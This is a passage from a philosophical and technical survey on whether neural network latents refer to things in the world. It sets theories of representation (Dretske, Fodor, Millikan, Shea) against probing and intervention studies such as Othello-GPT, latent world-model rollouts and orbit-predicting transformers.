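where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No latent can carry more information about the ball than about the pixels. If a latent referred to whatever it carried most information about, every latent would refer to pixels.

Dretske's solution was to consider systems that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Suppose the model also has a pressure sensor under the ball's track and can work out the position from either the image or the sensor. Then $z = 30$ guarantees that the ball is at 30 cm but doesn't guarantee a patch in the image, because in the dark there is none. It still guarantees either a certain kind of patch or a certain pressure reading. Dretske answered that a creature that keeps learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of alternatives. But a network with frozen weights has one, the set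 of inputs for which the encoder gives 30.

The painted ball is a worse problem, because if it can also produce $z = 30$, then $z = 30$ guarantees only that there is a real ball or a painted one. That much is true even when the ball is painted, so there is no error. Dretske suggested that a signal gets its meaning only from the situations in which a creature learned to use it. If all of them involved real balls, a later response to a painted one is a mistake. Critics replied that nobody can say when an animal's learning ends. This objection is weaker for a network, since developers usually stop training at a definite step. But a painted ball would have produced the same value during training if anyone had filmed one, so it is unclear whether $z$ ever carried the information that the ball was real.

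According to the simple form of the theory, the chance network carries the same information as its trained twin once someone connects the camera. But if meaning depends on a learning period, the chance network's latents have no meaning.

### Asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to allow for error without appealing to learning. Roughly, $z$ refers to $F$ if it is a law that $F$s cause $z$, and anything else that causes $z$ does so only because $F$s do. Painted balls would not cause $z$ if real balls didn't, but real balls would still cause $z$ if painted ones didn't.

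The condition has the awkward result that $z$ refers to the patch in the image, not to the ball. The ball affects $z$ only through the patch. If patches stopped affecting $z$, balls would stop too, but if the ball became transparent, a patch from a projector would still affect $z$. So the ball's link to $z$ depends on the patch's, and not the reverse. Fodor replied that no single pattern of light is essential, since a thing looks different in every position and lighting, and that an open-ended list of patterns does not figure in laws. A frozen encoder again makes this reply harder to defend, because the encoder maps all the patterns in question to the same value, and that is a definite property they share.

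The painted ball is also a difficult case. If it produces exactly the same pixels as a real ball, any change to the network that breaks one ball's link to the latent also breaks the other's. Repainting the wall breaks only the painted ball's link, and repainting the real ball breaks only the real ball's, so neither link depends on the other. One could restore the asymmetry by allowing retraining. If real balls had looked different, training on clips of them would have produced a latent that doesn't respond to the painting, whereas a different painting would have changed nothing. But then the condition depends on how the network was trained, which Fodor wanted to avoid, and the chance network fails it because nobody trained it. If only the network's present dispositions matter, the chance network does as well as the trained one, and neither network's response to a perfect painting counts as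 an error.

### Function

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the idea that an error is a failure to perform a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain the notion of function that most such theories use. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for their relation to real edges. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it malfunctions, and this malfunction is a misrepresentation.

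Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use a state, which she calls its consumers. Roughly, $z$ refers to $F$ if selection kept the consumers because they did something useful with $z$, and they could do it because $z$ matched $F$. In a robot that catches balls, the consumer is the arm. Past catches succeeded because the ball was at the position $z$ encoded, and a patch of light in the right place would not have been enough. So $z$ is about the ball, and the robot makes an error when it grabs at a painting of one.

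However, a state's function does not always make it about the distal object. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Millikan holds that the state that triggers the snap is about food, because eating kept such frogs alive. Karen Neander, who also relies on selection, holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of detecting such things. Likewise, the robot's latent could be about the ball if we go by its consumer, or about a round bright thing if we go by the system that produces it. It is even harder to say what the latent is about in the ball model on its own, because its consumer there is the decoder, which only draws pixels.

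The chance network has no history of selection, so its latents have no functions and refer to nothing. Millikan accepts this kind of result. Defenders can point out that many familiar properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, has the same paper and ink as a real one but isn't money. However, the chance network would guide a robot's arm just as well as the trained one. Defenders therefore have to say that the correlation between $z$ and the ball explains the arm's catches, while reference explains something more, such as why the trained network has a latent like this.

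### Exploited structure

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory adds relations between states to the account. Søgaard (2025) describes the theory in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. It concerns cases where a relation among representations corresponds to a relation among things in the world. The correspondence is exploitable if the system is systematically sensitive to the relation among representations and the relation in the world matters to the system. It fixes content if it also explains, without any intermediate step, how the system succeeds at its tasks.

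For the robot, the relation among representations could be the distance between two values of $z$, and the relation in the world could be the distance between two places on the table. If the robot moves its arm twice as far when the values are twice as far apart, it is using the correspondence. This partly answers Newman's objection, because a relation that someone made up by listing pairs would not explain any of the robot's catches.

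The structure of the latents can sometimes show whether they represent the ball or its image, even when covariation can't. Suppose the camera views the table at an angle. A ten-centimetre gap from left to right covers 40 columns of pixels at one metre from the camera and only 20 at two metres. If equal gaps on the table always correspond to equal gaps in the latents, then the latents have the structure of the table, not the image. If the camera points straight down, the two structures differ only in scale, and this test can't distinguish them.

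The robot that reaches for the painted ball hits the wall, so Shea can count that as an error. The chance network has no contents at first, but on his account it could soon acquire some, because a system can gain functions by learning or by doing things that help it persist.

Søgaard reports an objection from Frances Egan. Which correspondence explains success "without an intermediate step" seems to depend on which explanation we find simplest, and it is hard to see how our preference for simple explanations could determine what a state in a network is about. In the ball case, we can explain a catch by the ball's position, or by the position of the patch of pixels that shows the ball plus the fact that the camera was working. Both explanations are true, though the first is simpler. Egan would rather rely on a thing's proper function, the job that selection or design produced it to do.

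### What a loss on pixels can select for

Nobody breeds ball models, but training resembles selection. At each step, training changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$ that compares the predicted frame $\hat x_\theta$ with the real one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\hat x_\theta, x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $z$ persists through millions of such steps because it lowers the loss, it seems to have a function in much the way that a heart does. Shea and others accept that learning can supply functions without any reproduction.

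The difficulty is still that the ball appears nowhere in the rule. Li and colleagues write the step from the world to the data as an observation function, $x = \alpha(w)$, which here stands for the lamp, the lens and the sensor. If $\alpha(w) = \alpha(w')$ for every clip, then training in $w$ and in $w'$ changes the network in the same way at every step, given the same random choices. A real ball and a cartoon with identical pixels would therefore produce identical networks. A successful match with the ball can't settle whether a latent is about the ball or the pixels, because a network that computes some function $h$ of the image also computes a function of the world, $h(\alpha(w))$. Every match with a feature of the image is therefore also a match with a feature of the world.

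Someone who explains reference by function can still say that the two identical networks refer to different things, because different things produced their clips. That position is consistent, but it makes the difference in reference depend on something training could not have responded to.

The loss discriminates a little more finely than this suggests. Suppose the ball moves four columns per frame, passes column 40 and goes behind a pillar. Five frames later there is no patch, but a good model has $z = 60$, which lets it draw the ball coming out at the right moment. If somebody stops the ball at column 52, $z$ is still correct as a summary of past frames, since $40 + 4 \times 5 = 60$, but it is wrong about the ball by eight columns. The ball doesn't emerge when the model predicts it will, and the loss goes up. Training on later pixels therefore penalises a mismatch between $z$ and a ball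 that nobody can see, so one can reject the idea that $z$ is only about the pixels received so far. The idea that $z$ is about where a patch will appear next is harder to reject, because that is what the loss measures. The painted ball sits still, so the model predicts every later frame of it correctly and incurs no penalty.

A robot that loses reward when its hand hits a wall is penalised for an effect in the world. The more such effects enter the loss, the more kinds of mismatch training can penalise, though a designer can always describe them as more sensor readings. If the latent refers to the ball because the designers built the model to follow one, then its meaning depends on the designers. Søgaard also points out that "proper function" is ambiguous here, since for an organism it means the traits that selection preserved, and for an artefact it means what somebody designed it to do.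 Language models, for example, have a training objective, but people also choose which ones to keep for quite different abilities.

### The Vector Grounding Problem

A language model has even less contact with the ball, because its data consist of words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything by themselves. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese with just a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols. In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about networks that compute with lists of numbers. They ask whether the networks' internal states and outputs can be about anything beyond patterns in language, apart from the meaning readers give them.

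They separate this from four other things that researchers call grounding, which link a word to stored images or movements, to other words, to entries in a database, or to what another speaker means by it. None of these explains how anything in the system connects with the world, since a stored image needs a referent as much as a word does. They imagine a model that receives recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and learns to predict the next moment. Its code for "football" would be linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. The model would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but it too would only be predicting the next item in a sequence of recordings.

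The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for reference. A system's internal states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. A language model that arose by chance would fail the second condition, so it would represent nothing.

The case for the first condition is fairly strong. People who live in the world write the text, so what they write varies with how things are. The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they know about it only from other people.

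The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, and that success at this depends only on words. They find the clearest example of a further function that depends on the world in the training that comes after next-word prediction. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well. Internal states that help to produce true answers persist through this process, and when such a state leads to a false answer, it has failed to perform its function. A model doesn't have to be accurate to meet the condition, because something can have a function and often fail to perform it.

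They also argue, more tentatively, that word prediction alone is sometimes enough. The same situation can be described in a huge number of ways, so a network that represents the situation needs far fewer parameters than one that memorises sentences. Training should therefore favour latents that represent what the sentences describe. They think this is most plausible for text with strict rules behind it, such as records of board games, where some experiments have found latents that match the board. The argument supports the claim that latents will be compact better than it supports any claim about what they refer to, because a network can represent two quantities just as compactly by their sum and difference.

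Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the problem is unsolved. One reason for doubt is that human raters reward what they believe to be true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" earns the reward. A state that matched the raters' beliefs would then do better than one that matched the facts, in the same way that a latent could match the camera's image instead of the ball.

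Surprisingly, this standard implies that cameras and bodies don't guarantee reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, which learns to match captions to images, a poor candidate because its training depends only on how the data are paired, not on how the world is. They say the same of SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into steps but never learns from whether the steps succeed. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a model with pixel inputs needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. The ball model therefore does no better than a chatbot by this standard, and possibly worse. They are more optimistic about recent robots whose training links images, actions and success.

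If training never separates two candidate contents, one could also decline to choose between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about a state's exact content are misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. This is reasonable when the ball and the patch always move together and nobody cares about the difference. It is less satisfactory once someone has painted a ball on the wall, because whether the model is mistaken depends on whether its latent is about the ball or the patch.

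### The words a model prints

A model's words might refer even if its latents don't. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how a community has used it. In their example, Lucy picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never had contact with the mathematician, and her only belief about him is false, but she can still use the name to refer to him. They argue that the history of the text a language model receives may likewise be enough to connect its words with the world.

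This is a plausible account of words, but it doesn't transfer to latents. A language model learns the word "ball" from people who already use it to refer to balls, but it doesn't get the directions in its network's activity from other speakers. It could print "the ball is on the left" and refer to a ball even if nothing inside it represented one. The ball model is the reverse case, since it has latents but no words.

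Søgaard arranges the debate into five positions, which differ partly on this point:

1. Language models have only syntax, meaning patterns in which forms follow which (John Searle; Emily Bender and Alexander Koller).
2. They also grasp how words relate to each other, for instance that buying a car is buying a vehicle, but their words don't refer (Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill).
3. They have reference because their internal models resemble the structure of what the words are about (Søgaard's own earlier work).
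4. They have reference because they take part in chains of communication (Mandelkern and Linzen).
5. Only chatbots that learn from human feedback have reference (Patrick Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière).

The last description makes Coelho Mollo and Millière's view sound a little too strict, given what they say about game records. Søgaard argues for a sixth position that combines internal structure with external history. He thinks structure is the more natural basis for the reference of colour words, and chains of communication for that of names.

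Søgaard argues against limiting reference to chatbots by pointing out that a language model might already be so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The chatbot would then refer and the original model would not, though they are identical, and the same would hold for all their copies. He finds this absurd. The case is similar to the chance network but more realistic, and people who think that history fixes reference will accept that identical networks can differ in whether they refer. They could also say that fine-tuning gives a model no new function if it changes no weights. Søgaard replies that a change to one weight at the hundredth decimal place would then decide whether a model refers, which is a real difficulty unless reference comes in degrees.

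He objects that externalism is too permissive. A network that had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters would qualify, since it was part of the same causal chain. He also notes that two networks trained on the same data can end up different if they start from different random weights, so the external history doesn't determine the result. Both points count against externalism as a theory of latents, but they count less against Mandelkern and Linzen, because the words in a printed book refer even though the book has learned nothing.

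Søgaard's case for structure also has a gap. He replies to Newman that the match between a model's vectors and the world isn't trivial, because the distance between vectors is fixed in advance and people can interpret the relations. Fixing the distance settles which relation counts inside the model, but Newman's objection was that one may choose any relation outside it, so the reply depends on the requirement that people can interpret the relation. Søgaard also distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to a representation of it, such as an image model's codes. He claims evidence only for weak reference, which for the ball means reference to the image.

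### Why some deny reference altogether

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, an octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the telegraph messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems to mean nothing by the word, even if its answers satisfy the islanders. Bender and Koller thought it would fail at some questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they assume an octopus whose answers never give it away. Without that practical test, the argument rests only on the intuition that the octopus means nothing by "coconut". An externalist can resist this intuition by pointing out that the octopus got the word from people who had coconuts.

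*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but rejects Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion, objecting that a speaker's intentions also help to determine reference. Its main argument is that one expression can have many interpretations, so a speaker's intentions have to select one, and language models lack the attitudes this requires. "Ball", for example, can mean a toy or a dance. A language model computes different vectors for the word in a sentence about tennis and a sentence about waltzes, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether this could select an interpretation in place of an intention. The argument concerns printed words, however. Neurons that detect edges have no intentions about what they stand for, so if they can represent edges, a latent's lack of intentions doesn't show that it represents nothing.

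A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objects more generally that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that making the causal story more complicated changes nothing in principle. This may well be right about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that internal states can be about things, and they say explicitly that this requires neither understanding nor consciousness. A second commenter raises a harder problem for them by asking about the simple controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine on course. The internal states of these controllers also persist because they guide successful behaviour. Someone who accepts the two conditions may have to accept that such a controller refers to something, or else add a third condition.

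Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether theories designed for animals are the right ones for networks. They want any replacement to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states. They also raise the possibility that a network's latents have contents that don't match human concepts. A latent for the ball's position plus its speed, like the one rotation produced earlier, would be a mild example of this.

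## Testing whether a network's latents track the world

Most theories on which the ball model's latent refers to the ball require some reliable connection between the two. Researchers can look for that connection in a trained network without first choosing a theory of reference. They can also test whether the network uses the latent for anything. These tests give the most direct evidence about whether a latent predicts and tracks, and only indirect evidence about whether it refers or whether its referent exists.

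### Two routes to a floor plan

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition of a world model with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors. A floor plan with the robot's place marked on it is a much simpler description of the same room. The network contains a model of the room if there are two routes from the room to the marked floor plan and both give the same result. On one route, a person looks at the room and marks the robot's place. The other route runs through the camera and the first layers of the network, and then applies a simple function to the activity there:

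$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the room, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the first part of the network and $g$ is the simple function. On the left, $\varphi$ maps the state of the room directly to the floor plan. In this example, the marked floor plan also contains enough to predict how the robot will move. With real networks, the two sides agree only approximately.

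The equation can hold for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. The ball's position can fail this condition. Suppose the ball covers nine white pixels, three in each of columns 10, 11 and 12. The column numbers of the white pixels add up to 99, and dividing by nine gives 11, the middle of the ball. If the ball always covers nine pixels, this calculation is a linear function of the image, so a linear probe can recover the position from the pixels without using the network's activity. Speed fails too if the input contains two frames, because it is the difference between two such averages. If the ball has bounced off a wall while hidden behind a pillar, a latent for its position would pass, because no linear function of the earlier frames gives that position.

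Whole systems can be present in the input in the same way. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a series of readings of one quantity usually contains a smoothly reshaped copy of the full state of the system that produced it. For a system with $n$ variables, $2n+1$ successive readings are enough, so five suffice for a pendulum, which has two variables. Text has a similar property. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent places and dates along linear directions, but Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. More work would be needed to show that the language models learned their representations rather than carrying them over from the text.

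They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function of the output gives it either. The ball's position fails this test too, because anyone can read it off the predicted frame, so the task more or less forces the network to represent it. The position latent still tracks the ball in all these cases, but because the tracking follows from what the pixels contain, it is little evidence that training produced anything.

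### Probes and their controls

A linear probe predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's activations. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and then measure the probe's errors on other examples.

The probe must be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. If a layer has 512 numbers and there are only 500 labelled examples, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always fit the labels exactly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new examples exposes this overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the quantity was already easy to compute from the input. To check that, Li and colleagues recommend a control based on work by Hewitt and Liang, which trains the same kind of probe on the output of a random function that takes the same input and has an output of the same size. The random function can be an untrained copy of the network, as in Abdullah X's experiments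 with hidden Markov models.

If a probe does much better than its controls, the network has a latent that tracks the quantity, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activity has two parts. One contains a good world model, but only the other feeds the later layers. A probe would find the world model, but deleting that model would not change any prediction.

Researchers test whether a latent affects a network's output by intervening on it. When Radford's team held the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron rarely determines the next character by itself, so Li and colleagues count it as a causal but incomplete world model.

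### Othello-GPT

The best-known tests of this kind use Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can move. The data included no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

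On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one opening, about a quarter of the game tree, the retrained network's top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got it down to 1.7% at the best layer, while on an untrained network their error stayed above 25%. This control matters because a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. Here the probe evidently couldn't work out the board from the moves without the trained network's activations.

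Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board from the network's activations if the squares are labelled from the point of view of the player about to move. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%, which had made the network's encoding of the board look complicated and nonlinear.

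A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m\,t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so a linear probe can't get the colour from them, though a probe with a hidden layer can. About 53% of squares are empty in the data of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, so a probe that recognised the empty squares but guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time ($0.53 + 0.47/2$), close to the figure of 75%.

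Other researchers have repeated the result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe's accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and the probe works even on a network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision.

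The first linear probes failed because the researchers had looked for a quantity that people use to describe the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a latent for something. The successful probe showed that the latent for a square tracks a relation between the disc there and the player whose turn it is. A disc that nobody touches is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the latent changes at every move even though nothing on the square does.

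Both teams also edited the latents. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activity step by step until their probe showed a board with one disc flipped. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test positions. Without editing, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Adding the direction for a flipped disc reduced the average to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

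These interventions support the claim that the latent helps prediction, which the probes alone could not. They also give some support to the claim that it refers, because an edited latent leads to moves that are wrong for the actual game but right for the altered board, as a mistaken representation of the board would. On theories that base reference on how a system uses its states, this can count as evidence that the latent is about the board. The edits don't settle the matter, because one could also describe the latent as being about which moves are legal. And nobody played the random games on a physical board, so the latent could refer at most to the position that the list of moves determines, or to a record of that position in the program that generated the games.

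The board latent explains only part of the network's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, legal moves can probably be predicted in easier ways, such as by checking which squares are empty. Editing the board latent still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to combine more than one method.

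### Predicting the latent and encoding the world

The Othello probes read one position at a time. For a network that controls something, it also matters whether its latents change in the way the world does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn this into a definition. Let $s$ be the true state, $a$ an action and $f(s,a)$ the true next state. Let $r(s)$ be the latent that the encoder produces from an observation history of state $s$, and let $\hat f$ be the network's own prediction of the next latent. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

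1. Predicting in latent space agrees with encoding the true next state: $\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a))$ for every state and action.
2. No two states share a latent: if $s \ne s'$, then $r(s) \ne r(s')$.

Suppose a robot is about to push the ball. We can get a latent for the ball after the push in two ways: encode the ball as it is now and have the network predict the latent, or push the ball, film it and encode the result. The first condition requires the two latents to be the same. The second condition is needed because a network that gave every state the same latent would pass the first perfectly.

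To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let the network predict $H$ steps ahead from its starting latent, supplying the actions but no new observations. They compare the predicted latent $\hat z_H$ with $z_H$, the latent that the encoder computes from what really happened. Their score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

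where $e$ runs over the test episodes and $\bar z_H$ is the average latent. A perfect prediction scores 100%. Always predicting the average scores 0%, and a network can do worse than that.

The score depends only on squared distances, so rotating the latents leaves it unchanged. More generally, any reversible recoding of a faithful model is also faithful, provided one recodes its predictions to match. A model with a perfect score could therefore have latents for the sum and difference of position and speed, rather than one for each.

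Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns from reward and from rebuilding its observations. TD-MPC2 learns from reward but does no rebuilding. LeWM is a joint-embedding predictor that learns with neither, and a separate planner uses it afterwards to choose actions. The researchers trained each of them in three simulated environments:

- Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Three numbers describe the state.
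- CartPole, where a cart moves along a rail to swing up a pole and balance it. The state takes five numbers.
- Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a small target. The state takes six numbers.

They trained one version of each model on images and another on the true state, with four random starting points for each. For testing, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps in every environment, using random movements that covered a wide range of states. They then trained nonlinear probes to predict the physical quantities from the latents, and expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

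Positions and angles were easy to read, with errors of 0–7% in most conditions. Velocities were harder, with errors of 3–22%, and models trained on images did much worse on them than models trained on the true state. One would expect velocity to be harder to read than position if a single image shows only position.

The rollouts were much less accurate. With image inputs, the predicted latents soon drifted from the encoded ones, and in CartPole the decoded predictions visibly diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, well under a second of simulated time. The agents could still succeed at their tasks. One version of TD-MPC2, given a single frame and the true velocities, had an LRC of 5% after 30 steps but earned a reward of 865 in CartPole, close to the 878 earned by the version trained on the full state. LeWM, given the same inputs, had an LRC of 94.4% but earned only 195.

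Reward is therefore a poor guide to whether the latents track the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the parts that choose actions and estimate future reward may compensate for errors in the predicted latents. LeWM has no such parts, so its planner depends entirely on the rollouts, and swinging up a pole takes more than 30 steps.

Probes can also miss a model's errors. In a separate simulation, the researchers kept a perfect encoding of CartPole's state and added noise only to the predictions of the next state. A probe could still read every quantity perfectly, but the reward and the LRC fell. When the predictions were exact and the encoder was noisy, the LRC collapsed, while the probe results and sometimes the reward stayed good. A low LRC can therefore come from either the encoder or the predictions.

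The researchers ran two more experiments to find the cause of the poor rollouts. In one, they supplied the true velocities to the image-based CartPole models. After ten steps, the LRC of TD-MPC2 with three frames rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. LeWM also improved, but DreamerV3 did not. In the other, they replaced the images with the true state, scrambled by reversible functions so that no information was lost. LeWM solved the task only with one layer of scrambling or none. Theorems about recovering latents describe what a network could learn under ideal conditions, and this result suggests that ordinary training can fall well short of that even when the input contains everything needed.

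The comparison isn't quite even. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random movement as the test, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on episodes they had generated while improving at the task, so some of the test states were probably less like their training data. But TD-MPC2 trained on the true state had the same disadvantage and scored 97.4% after ten steps, so unfamiliar states can't explain most of its poor results with images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples, from deliberately simple environments, to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model.

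The position and velocity probes support the claim that the latents track the world, and a high LRC supports the claim that they predict. Neither measure tests what a latent refers to, since a latent that refers to the patch of pixels could do equally well on both. The researchers read the true state from the simulator, so its existence isn't in question here.

### Orbits without gravity

The quantities in CartPole are ones that people would look for in any description of the scene. Force is further from what the camera records. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

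$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would make the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions as sequences of symbols by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next symbol. Its predictions were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

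They used an inductive bias probe, which examines how the network learns something new. An ordinary probe can't show which description of the state the network uses, because many different descriptions may be readable from the same activity. They created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each and labelled the examples with a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They retrained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers on other orbits. If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should treat orbits in similar states similarly. For comparison, they ran the same test on simple learners that were given the true state.

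The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. When the researchers retrained it on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, it also predicted the rest poorly, though a simple learner given the true state predicted them well.

They also retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to find the law that its predictions followed. They found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The learner with the true state produced Newton's law every time. This test is harder to interpret than the test of force vectors, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path. A network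 that receives only positions therefore has little information about the mass, which it needs to estimate the strength of the force. In the vector test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses from the problem.

The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is evidence that the network predicts orbits but doesn't organise them by their Newtonian state. Something inside the network could still track force, because they tested what it could easily learn rather than examining its internal activity.

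The same distinction helps explain Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello, which at first seem to contradict the earlier ones. They trained a transformer on Othello moves, then retrained copies on small sets of boards with random labels. One score, with 1 as the best value, measures how consistently a network gives the same answer to different move sequences that lead to the same board. It was 0.70 with training on moves and 0.71 without. Another score, which measures how well a network separates different boards, was 0.62 with that training and 0.84 without. Networks trained on moves tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

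A network could contain a readable board, use it to choose moves and still not use it when learning an unrelated task from 100 examples. Even so, the grouping is a reason to be cautious about what the latents refer to. If they respond mainly to differences that affect the next move, they may be about legal moves at least as much as about the discs.

### Two positions or a hundred

In a reply, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so nothing in its input indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It has to learn the arrangement of space from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, and looked for the direction in its codes that best matched each coordinate. The $R^2$ was only about 0.86. A circular orbit,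 plotted along these directions, became four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space will have trouble computing distance, and Newton's law requires distance. (The map could be stored in a nonlinear form, as the authors concede.)

More data and fewer bins both improve the map, but having very few bins makes the predictions coarse. Liu and colleagues therefore fed the coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers. But this let small errors accumulate when the network predicted many steps ahead, and its planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than networks that used bins.

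It still didn't have a precise latent for force. That depended on how many past positions it received. Newton's law says that force determines acceleration, so for a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\mathbf F(\mathbf r_t)}{m}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the force. Two positions are therefore enough. A network given a hundred positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

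Liu and colleagues simulated single planets on elliptical orbits, with 100 positions each, and used linear probes to look for force and the parameters of the ellipse. In a network with a context of two positions, the probes recovered force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the ellipse's parameters with only about 0.9. In a network with a context of 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

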